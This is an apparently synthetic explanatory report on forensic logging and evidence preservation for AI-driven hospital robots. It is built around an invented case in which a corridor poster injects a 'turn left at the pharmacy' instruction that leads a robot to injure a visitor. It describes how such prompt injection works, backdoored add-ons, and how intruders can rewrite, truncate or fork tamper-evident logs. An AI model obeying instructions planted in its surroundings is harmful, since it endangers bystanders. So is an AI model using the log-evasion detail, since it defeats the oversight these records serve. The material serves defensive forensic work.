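A robot that records everything continuously gives investigators the most evidence, but six months of recordings take up about 20 TB per robot. Many recorders instead use a rolling buffer, in which new data overwrite the oldest until a trigger, such as a knock on the bumper, freezes the contents. This works well for mechanical faults, whose signs tend to appear just before the accident, but poorly for prompt injection, because a model can receive an instruction long before acting on it.

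Suppose the poster hangs by the lifts and tells robots carrying samples to turn left at the pharmacy. The robot passes it at 13:57:40, and the model copies the instruction into its notes for the trip. At 14:03:22 the robot reaches the pharmacy, turns left and hits the visitor. The impact on the bumper makes the robot save its buffer, which holds the last 60 seconds. The saved video therefore begins at 14:02:22, nearly five minutes after the robot passed the poster, and shows the robot turning beside a blank wall. An expert with only this clip might well conclude that the model had simply made a mistake, and in an English civil court that conclusion could make the operator liable.

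The last saved context would be more useful than the clip because it includes the model's notes. If the notes kept the poster's wording, investigators have the instruction itself. If they contain only "left at pharmacy, per sign", investigators know that a sign was involved but not its wording or whether it was hostile, and would need the context from 13:57:40 to find out. The server should therefore keep every context for at least the whole trip, and a history of changes to the robot's long-term memory for much longer, in case someone planted an entry there.

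A collision trigger also fails when the robot does not detect the collision. A visitor whom the robot brushed against may complain the next morning, after the buffer has overwritten the recording. Engineers can add triggers for leaving the planned route, an emergency stop or a button press by staff, but a longer buffer is simpler. At 9 GB an hour, a 1 TB drive holds 111 hours of video, or about nine working days, so limited storage alone hardly justifies a one-minute buffer.

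The hospital could also delete the video after a while and keep only its hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data change. One 32-byte hash for each second of video from each camera would take about 1 GB in six months. If the police or the visitor's lawyers later produced a copy of the original file, the hashes would show whether it had been altered. But nobody can recover a picture from a hash, so if no copy survived, the poster's words would be lost.

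Given the budget, it makes sense for the hospital to keep contexts with their pictures, model outputs, commands and logins for at least six months, which would need less than 2 TB per robot. It could delete video after a week or two unless a trigger or a complaint had blocked deletion. It has to keep records of a known incident much longer, because someone injured in England normally has three years to sue.

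### The privacy of bystanders

The stronger argument for short retention is privacy. A camera at waist height in a hospital films patients in gowns, names on whiteboards and distressed relatives, and a microphone picks up conversations about diagnoses. Lu and Tang (2025), in *Multimodal Data Storage and Retrieval for Embodied AI*, note that assistive robots in psychotherapy and elder care process highly sensitive data. The context can also be sensitive, such as when the nurse's order names a patient.

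European and British data protection law requires an organisation to collect no more personal data than its purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. The law doesn't set a number of days. A hospital would struggle to justify keeping six months of corridor video in case of a lawsuit, but could more easily justify keeping the clip of an actual collision. People can normally ask an organisation to erase their data, but the organisation may keep data it needs for a legal claim.

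Blurring faces before storage would protect bystanders but change the evidence. An expert who wants to rerun the decision needs the picture the model received, because a blurred copy might produce a different answer. Saving only the text that a reading program finds in each picture would protect people even more, but the record would omit any instruction the program failed to recognise. A hospital can avoid both problems by encrypting the original pictures and requiring two people, such as a records manager and a data protection officer, to unlock them after an incident. The footage may also be the visitor's best evidence for a claim.

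### Recorders that already exist

The best-known proposal for a robot recorder is the ethical black box. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford have argued since 2017 that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) supported the idea but left further research to decide what the box should record, how often and over what period, and how to protect privacy.

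*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of an open standard for a robot's data recorder. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot disturb the robot. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. The draft has fields for motor commands and actual positions, several kinds of sensor, sound clips, camera pictures, typed or spoken commands, the robot's replies, and a code for each decision with an optional reason.

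All of those fields are optional. In an operational record, the draft requires little beyond the date, the times, the record's size and a checksum, a number that reveals accidental damage, so a recorder could comply without saving any pictures or decisions. The first sample code Winfield published, in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), was written for a small robot but left out its camera. The draft suggests recording motors about every two seconds and camera images about every ten. A hospital robot moving at one metre per second would travel ten metres between pictures and could pass a poster without recording it.

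The draft also has no field for the context or the AI model's version, although manufacturers may add their own fields. The command field would hold the nurse's harmless order. The log could record "Turn left, follow sign" as a decision and its reason, but it would not include the sign's wording.

The draft sensibly stores the robot's own time next to the recorder's, in case the two clocks differ. Its sample log shows how confusing a wrong time can be. A command to run appears between entries made at 08:40:38 and 08:40:40 but is stamped 08:40:27, the same time as an earlier command to halt. This is presumably a copying error, but in a real case an investigator would have to explain it.

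Many robots can already save far more than the draft requires, in a format called a ROS bag. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is widely used software that lets a robot's programs exchange messages on named channels, or topics, such as one for the front camera and another for wheel speeds. A recording program saves each message, with its time, from the topics an engineer has selected. The messages can include full camera frames and every motion command, so a bag can record what happened in the corridor in great detail.

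A bag contains only what passed through ROS while someone had the recorder running. If the hospital's server assembles the context outside ROS and sends it to the cloud, the bag will not include it. The recorder can also drop messages when the computer is busy, and White and Caiazza measured how often their own design did this. In 2019 they listed recording "services" and "actions", the requests that programs send each other directly, as future work. Later versions of the software can record both, but an older robot may run a version that cannot. Their recorder logs the time each message arrived, which may differ from the time the camera took the picture.

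Vehicle recorders are the most mature of these devices but the least suited to detecting prompt injection. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an aircraft's flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's event data recorder as little as 30 seconds. The car's recorder was designed for crashes and stores measurements such as speed, braking and seat-belt use. It would show that a car accelerated towards a pedestrian, but not that its AI model had received an instruction to proceed from a sign.

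### What the law requires

None of the general European rules on logging would clearly require the hospital to keep the poster's text. The table compares them with rules for road vehicles. Those rules do not apply to a hospital robot, but they show what lawmakers have required elsewhere.

| Rule | Where and when it applies | What it requires | Would a compliant log contain the poster's text? |
|---|---|---|---|
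| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | High-risk AI, mostly outside machinery, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Event logs, kept for at least six months | Only if the provider chose to log inputs |
| New AI requirements under the EU Machinery Regulation | High-risk AI in machinery, by 2 August 2028 | Requirements reflecting Articles 12, 19 and 73 of the AI Act | Depends on the final wording |
| EU Machinery Regulation, software changes | Machinery, from 20 January 2027 | Evidence of interventions, with a five-year log | No |
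| EU Machinery Regulation, safety decisions | Some machinery with "self-evolving" behaviour, from 20 January 2027 | Data on safety decisions, kept for one year | Very unlikely |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected products, in full from 11 December 2027 | Records of relevant internal activity, such as access and changes | Very unlikely |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Cars with automated lane keeping | Times of events such as activation and emergency manoeuvres | No |
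| US federal rule 49 CFR Part 563 | Cars fitted with event data recorders | Speed, braking and similar data around a crash | No |
| California Vehicle Code, section 38750 | Autonomous vehicles on public roads | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | Yes, if a camera recorded it in that time |

#### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

*Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) of the European Union's AI Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These must include events relevant to spotting risks, monitoring the product after sale and monitoring its use. The article has no general rule on whether the log must include what the system received. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the article into a checklist for developers, lists "metadata only or full payload" as a choice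 for them to make. The checklist also covers whether the logs record what an outside AI component returned, which the hospital should check for its cloud model.

The law is more specific about remote biometric identification. Logs of its use must include the input data that led to a match, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from VDE, the German electrical engineering association. A draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, adds some detail for other systems, but VDE's summary lists mainly error codes, failed operations, recovery steps, times and component identifiers, and a robot that obeys instructions on a poster may report no error. Neither this standard nor its European companion was final as of June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

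A voluntary security standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, goes somewhat further. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes the standard's requirement to log AI interactions "with session context and AI-specific telemetry". A developer could take "session context" to mean the full text the model received, or just a session number.

*Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, subject to data protection law. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, here the organisation running the robot. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner after a death. Until they have informed the authorities, providers must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later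 inquiry into the causes. This rule protects existing evidence but does not create a record of the poster.

In July 2026 the European Union changed when and how these duties apply to robots. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. For machinery, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removed most of the AI Act's high-risk duties. Articles 12, 19, 26 and 73 will therefore not apply directly to the AI in a robot that counts as machinery.

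The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, requires the Commission to reflect the section containing Article 12, along with Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, but not Article 26. Article 19 covers only logs under the provider's control, and in the hospital case the most important record, the assembled contexts, is on the hospital's own server. The operator may therefore have no duty under these rules to keep that record, unless the Commission or national law adds one.

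The new requirements will also cover only high-risk AI, and the robot's planner may not qualify. A product's AI is high-risk only if the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The amended definition of a safety component covers parts meant to prevent or reduce risks and parts whose failure endangers people. The robot's safety controller clearly fits. The maker could argue that the planner only automates deliveries, while the visitor's lawyers would reply that its failure injured someone. If the maker won that argument, the requirements might cover the safety controller, which failed to stop the robot, but not the planner, which received the poster's words.

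#### Machinery and cybersecurity rules

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, legitimate or not. A log of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years after each upload. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus carve-out* confirms that the regulation still applies from 20 January 2027. These records would help greatly against a claim of takeover, but they would contain nothing about the poster, because it changed no software.

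For machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", the regulation also requires a record of how software-based safety systems reached their decisions, kept for one year. In the hospital, this record might show that the safety controller detected the visitor and why it let the wheels keep turning. A maker whose model does not change after delivery could argue that nothing in the robot evolves, so the duty does not apply.

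The regulation provides for both logs "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Lawyers will probably dispute whether that word prevents a criminal court or an injured visitor from obtaining them. The maker might not hand over the logs to an operator who needs them for a defence.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the European Union's security law for connected products, requires products to record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access to data and functions and changes to them. Users can opt out, so the hospital may have switched the feature off. Even when it is on, the requirement does not clearly cover saving the robot's photograph of a wall, since taking photographs and planning routes are part of its normal work.

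#### Rules for road vehicles

Recorder rules in the United States and China are more developed for road vehicles than for indoor robots. China's mandatory national standard for recorders in automated vehicles, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026. In December 2024, the American road safety regulator decided that event data recorders in future car models must cover the 20 seconds before a crash, up from 5. The data still concern the car's movement and controls.

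California's rule for autonomous vehicles comes closest to what the hospital case needs. It requires a separate mechanism to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. Under a similar rule for hospital robots, a recorder that saved only the minimum would capture a poster that the robot passed just before turning, but not one by the lifts that it had passed more than five minutes earlier.

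## Making the records show tampering and gaps

Even if the hospital kept every record it should, the prosecution would have reason to distrust them, because the operator's server wrote them and the operator's staff have held them since. A saved context containing the words "turn left at the pharmacy" would greatly help the defence, but anyone with an administrator's password could have added those words the day after the collision. An intruder who took over the server could also have edited its logs. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for investigating AI agents, starts by assuming that "the record is produced by the suspects".

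Robots of this type may have no defence against such edits. In their April 2026 threat model, Nagaraja and colleagues found no signed, integrity-protected logs at any of the five components they checked, which ranged from the screen where the user types orders to the robot. The cloud model gave no proof of which reply it had generated, and the external camera sent pictures without signed timestamps. They concluded that after an accident nobody could reliably trace an unsafe movement to an order, a plan, a sensor reading or network interference. They analysed a typical layout on paper rather than surveying products, so some robots on sale may have better protection.

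### Chaining the entries together

Nobody can stop a person with full control of a computer from editing a file on it, but engineers can make the edit show. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry depends on the entry before it:

hₙ = H(n, entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here n is the entry's number and H is a public hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any amount of data into 32 bytes. *Traceable World State* (2026), a logging design for robots, uses almost the same formula. Three invented entries from the hospital show how the formula works, with each hash shortened to four characters.

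| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:03:20, context sent, with picture of a sign | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 14:03:21, plan: turn left, follow sign | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | 14:03:22, wheel command: left | 7be2 | 90d5 |

If someone changes "follow sign" in entry 2 to "avoid trolley", an examiner who recomputes the entry's hash gets, say, 3f08 instead of 7be2. The forger can overwrite 7be2 with 3f08, but entry 3 still contains 7be2 as its previous hash, so the mismatch just moves to entry 3. If the forger deletes entry 2, entry 3 refers to a hash that no remaining entry has, and the entry numbers jump from 1 to 3.

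A forger can then recompute entry 3 and everything after it. The hash function is public, so this requires no secret, and the resulting chain is valid. Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If the forger removes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, and nobody could tell from them alone that the log once continued.

Both tricks fail if somebody outside the hospital holds a copy of the latest hash. If the hospital's insurer received 90d5 at 14:03:23, a rewritten or shortened log will not match it. Sending one 32-byte hash a minute takes about 23 kilobytes over a 12-hour day, so data volume is no reason not to do it.

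Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, likewise warn that a chain alone does not stop anyone from deleting or replacing the whole log. The decision log they designed for robots also labels each value with where it entered the system, such as the operator, the camera or the robot's memory. Their example is a hospital delivery robot that reads a notice redirecting it to another nurse station. In the invented case, the poster defence would have its most direct support if the operator had such a log and it labelled the order to turn left "camera". They have not yet tested the design with ROS or in a simulator.

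### Keys that an intruder cannot recover

A robot that is often offline cannot send out a hash every minute, so its log needs protection that keeps an intruder from secretly changing entries written before the takeover. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee were the first to define this protection. Schneier and Kelsey proposed a similar system in 1998 in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The logging machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry, the machine uses the current key to compute an authentication code, hashes that key to get the next one, and destroys the old key. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so an intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501 and cannot forge the first 500. The intruder can still delete those entries, but the trusted computer will detect the deletion when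 the two machines next communicate.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no security measure can protect log entries written after an intruder takes over the machine, because the intruder then controls what it logs. They also note that software can detect deleted entries, but preventing deletion requires write-once storage or a paper printout.

The trusted computer can work out every key, so if the hospital's operator runs it, the scheme protects the log from an intruder but not from the operator. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines record each other's latest hashes in their logs, so that a forger has to alter several logs consistently. This would add little protection for twenty robots with one owner, but it might add more for a hospital robot and a lift made and maintained by another company.

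### Proving one entry without showing the rest

To check one entry in a chain, an examiner needs everything between that entry and a hash the examiner trusts. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* estimated that this could take 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million events. Their prototype needed 3 kilobytes for the same check because it arranged the hashes in a tree.

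transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains such a tree with four records. The log's keeper hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes the two pair hashes together to get a single top hash. To prove that record 3 belongs to the tree, the keeper supplies the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The examiner adds record 3, recomputes the top hash and compares it with a trusted copy. Every extra level doubles the number of records, so a million records need 20 levels (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). The proof is then 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes.

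This helps the hospital with privacy as well as speed. It can hand over the context for 14:03:22 with its short proof and withhold the rest of the day's records, which contain patients' names. Crosby and Wallach also describe a version in which the keeper deletes old entries under an agreed rule and can prove that it deleted nothing else. Such a log could still be verified after the routine deletion of corridor video.

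A tree can also provide a short proof that today's log extends yesterday's. Without one, the keeper could show one history to the police and another to the visitor's lawyers, each consistent in itself. But Crosby and Wallach stress that somebody has to ask for these proofs. If the keeper knows that nobody will check a particular top hash, the keeper can tamper with the entries beneath it undetected.

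### Numbering each channel to expose gaps

Hash chains and trees protect only what reaches the log. If the server never logged the context with the poster in it, every hash would still match. Sardianos and colleagues therefore number each channel's entries in sequence, with separate counts for contexts, tool calls and notes to memory. If the log contains contexts 7,201, 7,202 and 7,204, an investigator knows that context 7,203 is missing and roughly when it should have been logged.

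Sequence numbers have to be assigned at a point that all the data must pass through. If a recorder numbers entries only as it writes them, an entry it never received leaves no gap in the numbering. In the hospital, the gateway that passes requests to the cloud model could number them, and the motor controller could separately record the number on each command it obeyed. A command that reached the wheels without passing through the server would then stand out.

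Gaps can also have innocent causes, such as a busy ROS recorder dropping messages, so a missing number shows that something was lost but not why. The hospital would need to know how often its robots normally lose data. Three missing pictures are weak evidence of tampering if the robot loses three every hour, but stronger evidence if it normally loses none. A gap becomes visible only when the next number arrives, so a recorder that stops for good leaves no gap. If the recorder wrote an entry every second to confirm that it was running, the last entry would show when it stopped.

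White and Caiazza's recorder keeps a separate hash chain for each ROS topic, so an examiner can verify the wheel commands without the camera images.

### Protected hardware, secure boot and attestation

An intruder with full control of a server can usually copy any signing key stored on it. Protected hardware prevents this by keeping the key in a separate chip, or in an isolated part of the processor, which signs data without releasing the key. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023), which also covers ROS robots, uses such a device to seal log files. It assumes an attacker who controls the whole system, possibly with physical access, but cannot extract the keys from the device. A valid signature then proves that this particular device signed the data, but an intruder may still be able to send the device false entries to sign.

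White and Caiazza go further and run the recorder itself inside the protected area. The recorder and the robot both sign each batch of hashes, and copies go to a shared ledger outside the robot. A forged batch could enter the ledger only if both had signed it. They measured the recorder's performance on a laptop-class processor, not on a working robot.

With secure boot, each program that runs as the robot starts up checks the maker's signature on the next program and starts it only if the signature is valid. This keeps out altered system software, but it leaves an investigator with little evidence unless the robot also recorded the checks.

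Attestation is a signed statement, usually from protected hardware, of which software or model was running at a given time. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) explains the usual method. As the computer starts, a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) accumulates a hash of each component in the order it loads. A checker, ideally independent of the operator, later sends a fresh random number. The chip signs its accumulated values together with that number, which shows that the statement is new. The checker then compares the values with those of the approved software.

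A matching result proves that the approved components loaded, but an intruder may have later exploited a flaw to take over one of them without changing any file that the chip had measured. A robot that followed instructions on a poster would also pass these checks, because the poster changes no software.

### Which model made the decision

To test whether the poster caused the turn, experts need the model that made the decision. The model's name may not identify it, because many providers offer aliases, short names that they redirect to newer versions, as well as names for fixed versions, or snapshots. Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* warns customers that an alias may expose them to "silent updates in model behavior".

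A model's name can mislead even specialists about whether its version is fixed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias, but documentation from Anthropic, which makes the model, describes it as a fixed snapshot and says that people often believe otherwise. Of the nine model providers the paper examined, all offered dated or versioned names, five documented a way to fix the version, and two published a central list of what their aliases currently referred to. None let an outsider verify that the model being served was the one in its safety documents.

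Even if the version is fixed, the provider may change its hidden instructions, its safety filters, or the rules that route a request to one model or another. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered instructions. One account blamed a bad update and the others rogue employees. A similar change at the hospital's provider an hour before the collision would be an alternative to the poster as an explanation, and the hospital's own files would contain no sign of it.

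Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months. They sent a single letter, "x", and compared the probabilities each model gave for its next token. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services. At the prices they used, hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year per service, so a hospital could easily afford to run them and keep the results. But only 23% of the services they could reach through one large gateway returned the necessary probabilities, and the test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

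It is also uncertain whether a service that resells a model is running the original. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a finding that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave outputs that did not fit the original model.

To remove these doubts, the system would have to bind each act to everything that produced it. For the turn at 14:03:22, the signed record could take this form:

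Sign(H(model), H(add-ons), H(settings), H(context), H(output), decision number, fresh random number)

If any item later changed, the signature would no longer match. The add-ons need their own hash because Al Nahian and colleagues put their backdoor there. The settings should include the standing instructions if the context doesn't contain them. The hospital also has to keep the data, not just the hashes.

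The hospital can arrange this itself if the model runs on its server or on the robot and the security chip measures the model file as it loads. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes another method for models that run on a device. The maker hides marks in the model's layers, and a protected part of the processor checks a sample of the layers and blocks any model that fails. Either method could expose a substituted model, but not a backdoor that was already there when the maker approved the file, because the backdoored model would match its reference.

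A cloud model is harder to check, since only the provider can see what runs. *AEX* (2026) proposes that providers sign a statement tying each request to its reply. In the hospital, this would show whether the model replied "turn left" or someone altered the reply afterwards. It would not independently prove which model replied. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt comes from the party whose honesty is in question, and that hardware attestation requires trusting the chip's maker instead.

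Song's alternative is a mathematical proof. The provider publishes a commitment to its model, hidden instructions and settings, and later proves that a reply came from them without revealing any of them. Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, but producing one took 450 seconds of graphics-processor time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. A robot that makes a decision every two seconds would therefore keep 225 graphics processors busy. The default settings are also too loose to catch an attacker who changes a single word, such as "right" to "left". They would expose a provider that used a cheaper model throughout, but they tolerate changes to just under half of the words in a reply.

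For now, the hospital can avoid aliases, save the version the provider reports with each reply, and regularly check for changes. These steps would make an unnoticed change less likely, but the hospital would still have to rely on the provider to say which model was running at 14:03:22.

### Three designs from 2026

Three recent designs combine these methods. All of them concern AI agents in general, and none has run on a robot.

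| Design | Main contribution | Built and tested? |
|---|---|---|
| HANSARD, by Sardianos and colleagues | Recording points that the agent cannot control | No, an architecture on paper |
| Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder* | A sealed log with hashes published outside | Yes, on simulated work and five records of a coding agent |
| Attestation of agent evidence, by Sokolov | A link between an act and the software and model behind it | A small experiment on an emulated security chip |

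HANSARD places recorders at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and task handoffs between agents. An agent cannot act without passing one of these points. The recorders keep their signing keys in protected hardware, number and chain their entries, and continuously publish hashes to an outside log. In the hospital, they would capture the model's context containing the poster, the note "left at pharmacy" and the call to the navigation software. No recorder sits between the camera lens and the server, so a robot would need at least one more.

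Before the system starts work, its owner also seals and publishes a list of what the system will record and which channels it is known to miss. If the hospital had listed contexts as recorded but could not produce the one for 14:03:22, a court would know that a record the hospital had promised to keep had disappeared. Sardianos and colleagues accept that a dishonest recorder can defeat the design if one organisation controls everything, so they want separate organisations to hold records that can contradict each other. They have not established how much overhead the design would add at working speed.

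Bindschaedler and colleagues built their recorder and found that it took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record each event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. They then tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two.

| Tampering | Chain only | Chain and tree | With hashes published outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
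| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two conflicting versions | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes only in the final entry, which has no later entry to reveal them. The tree caught these changes because the recorder had already sealed a hash of every entry in the batch. An intruder who could cut off the end of the log together with its seals would escape detection by the tree too, so Bindschaedler and colleagues say that detecting this requires copies on another machine. The test was small and produced no false alarms, and its results follow from how chains and trees work.

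Their recorder publishes its hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. With batches of 100 events, they put the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network. If a robot sends 500 wheel commands a second for 12 hours, logging every command as an event would cost nearly $500 a day, while logging only its 21,600 contexts would cost about 50 cents. But a batch of 100 contexts takes 200 seconds to fill, and until the recorder publishes it, someone who controls the server could rewrite it. The hospital's recorder should therefore close and publish the batch as soon as the bumper registers a knock. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that parties who can agree in advance on a trusted timestamping service or public log may find that simpler and cheaper than a blockchain.

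The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly to protect privacy and partly because providers may forbid logging it. This is a drawback for the poster defence, because an explanation such as "following the sign" would be missing unless the hospital saved it separately.

Sokolov's experiment also links the record to the model. The emulated chip signed a hash of the agent's recorded outcome together with a fresh random number and a value standing for the model. The checker accepted the unaltered record. It flagged a mismatch when Sokolov changed the value for the model, and it rejected an old statement replayed as new and a forged outcome attached to a genuine signature. A hospital could use the same steps to show that the plan to turn left came from a server with the approved model loaded. But Sokolov never measured a real model file, and an emulated chip is only software, so the experiment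 shows that the method can work but not that it withstands an attack.

### Intact entries can still be false

Even a perfect log proves only that nobody has altered its entries since the recorder wrote them, and those entries may have been false from the start. If someone had fed the robot false sensor data, the recorder would seal a false picture of the corridor. If an intruder already controlled the server at 14:00, every later entry could be fabricated and still have a valid signature. The log can also prove that the model wrote "following the sign" when explaining its plan, but Sardianos and colleagues refuse to treat an agent's account of its own reasoning as evidence of the cause, because such accounts are unreliable.

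If the hospital's log contains a picture of the poster in the context for 14:03:20, and the insurer received the matching hash at 14:04, the operator cannot have added the picture the next day. That answers the prosecution's simplest objection, but the operator could still have hung the poster at 13:50.

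## Securing the evidence after the incident

At 14:04 the visitor is on the floor, the robot is still switched on, and the poster may still be on the wall. Much of the evidence is in the corridor, in the memory of running computers and on other companies' servers, rather than in the hospital's logs. Nurses and porters will be the first people to deal with it.

### The first hour in the corridor

Staff should help the visitor first and then make sure the robot cannot move again. On many mobile robots, the emergency stop cuts power to the wheels but leaves the computer running, which helps the investigation.

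Unless the battery is smoking or the robot is dangerous in some other way, staff should keep it running on external power until a specialist has copied its working memory. Switching the computer off erases that memory, which may hold the last camera frames, messages between programs and traces of an intruder who never wrote anything to storage. It may also lock encrypted storage that only the maker can reopen. But a running robot overwrites old video and gives any hostile program time to delete its traces. If no specialist can come in time, somebody has to choose between a normal shutdown, which closes files properly but may clear temporary ones, and pulling out the battery, which may damage a recording in progress.

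Responders should disconnect the robot from the network within minutes, because someone could use the connection to wipe or update it remotely. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent data about itself to remote servers every 300 seconds, and that its update service could also receive commands. Responders have to press the emergency stop before disconnecting the robot, since some robots drive back to their dock when they lose the connection. Blocking the hospital robot at the wireless access points is better than changing a setting on the robot, because changing a setting would alter its files. Disconnecting the robot will not stop a deletion already scheduled on it, and may interrupt the upload of the last log hashes.

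The hospital's server needs the same treatment. If it is a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a larger one), its administrators can save its memory and storage together before disconnecting it.

Meanwhile, someone should guard the poster. An investigator should photograph it in place, with a ruler beside it and from the height of the robot's camera, along with the robot's position and the lighting. A gloved officer can then put the poster in a paper envelope to protect any fingerprints. The investigator should also photograph every sign and screen on the route, because the robot may have read the instruction by the lifts more than five minutes earlier. Screens are urgent because their owner can change the message remotely. Photographing each device's clock beside an accurate one will help investigators line up the logs later.

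Staff should not ask the robot why it did harm, because the question and the reply would enter its context and perhaps its saved memory.

### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers first collect the evidence that will disappear soonest. RFC 3227, an internet guideline from 2002, puts the processor and working memory first and archives last. In August 2026, Dehghantanha and Homayoun proposed a similar order for AI systems, with nine layers that follow the stages of running and training a model. The table applies these layers to the hospital robot, using illustrative holders and times.

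| Layer | Item in the hospital case | Who holds it | How fast it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory | The model's intermediate calculations, on the chips that run it | Model provider | Within seconds |
| 2. Assembled context | Standing instructions, the nurse's order, the picture of the poster | Hospital server, and the provider that receives it | With the request, unless somebody saves it |
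| 3. Data in transit | The plan returning from the cloud, tool replies, wheel commands | Hospital network, and the provider for its own tools | At once, unless a recorder is already running |
| 4. Host memory | Working memory of the robot and server | Hospital | At power-off or restart, and partly before |
| 5. Logs | Requests, replies, routing and errors | Hospital and provider | After a day to several months, depending on settings |
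| 6. Retrieved documents | Maps and notices that the model can look up | Hospital | At the next edit |
| 7. Saved actions and agent memory | Tool calls, and the note "left at pharmacy" | Hospital | At the next trip or clean-up |
| 8. Model weights | The trained model itself | Provider | When the provider retires the version |
| 9. Training data and history | The examples and process that produced the model | Developer | Often after years |

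The contents of the first three layers will be gone before anyone reaches the robot. Dehghantanha and Homayoun think current tools largely can't recover data from accelerator memory unless someone prepared for it before the incident. An investigator can therefore get the context only from a saved copy, and the urgent work starts with host memory.

Their rule is to collect the most short-lived evidence within reach first, even if more durable evidence would prove more. In the hospital, this means copying the server's working memory before the saved context, which is stronger evidence but will probably still be there in an hour.

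Real systems do not always follow this order. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that can run programs, send messages and keep its own notes. It deletes its general logs after 24 hours, but it may delete its list of delegated tasks after 60 minutes, even though that list belongs to the supposedly more durable seventh layer. Investigators therefore need to check the actual deletion settings early. The order also leaves out physical evidence such as the poster, which a cleaner could take down before anyone has copied any files.

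### Copying the memory and the storage

A specialist copies a robot's working memory by running a small program on the robot, usually with an administrator's password. *A forensic investigation of robot operating system*, a 2017 paper, describes doing this on ROS devices with the tools LiME and dd. The program overwrites a little of the memory as it runs, but *Forensic Investigation in Robots* (Janarthanan and Zargari, 2024) reports that, in this earlier work, investigating the live system disrupted ROS more than copying its memory did. The specialist should therefore copy the memory before investigating the live system, and should record every command. Investigators can later search the copy for signs of a takeover, although software for finding an AI program's data in it is still immature.

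Next, the examiner connects the robot's storage drive through a write blocker, which allows reading but prevents writing, and copies the entire drive. *Forensic Analysis of the HackRF One with PortaPack Mayhem Firmware* (2026), a study of a radio device, recommends copying the whole physical card rather than one partition, and keeping the copying tool's hash report with the copy. A complete copy includes space where deleted files may survive. The examiner then seals the original in a bag and does all further work on duplicates. If the storage is soldered to the circuit board, the examiner may have to read the chip directly or settle for the files that the robot's software can export.

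Updating or restoring the hospital's server before anyone has copied it could erase the evidence of a takeover. The hospital's IT staff will want to repair the system quickly, and CSC, the Isle of Man's government cyber security centre, lists updating components, resetting passwords and restoring a known good state among the typical recovery steps after an AI incident. If the hospital needs its other robots back that afternoon, it can run them from a replacement server.

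### Requests to outside companies

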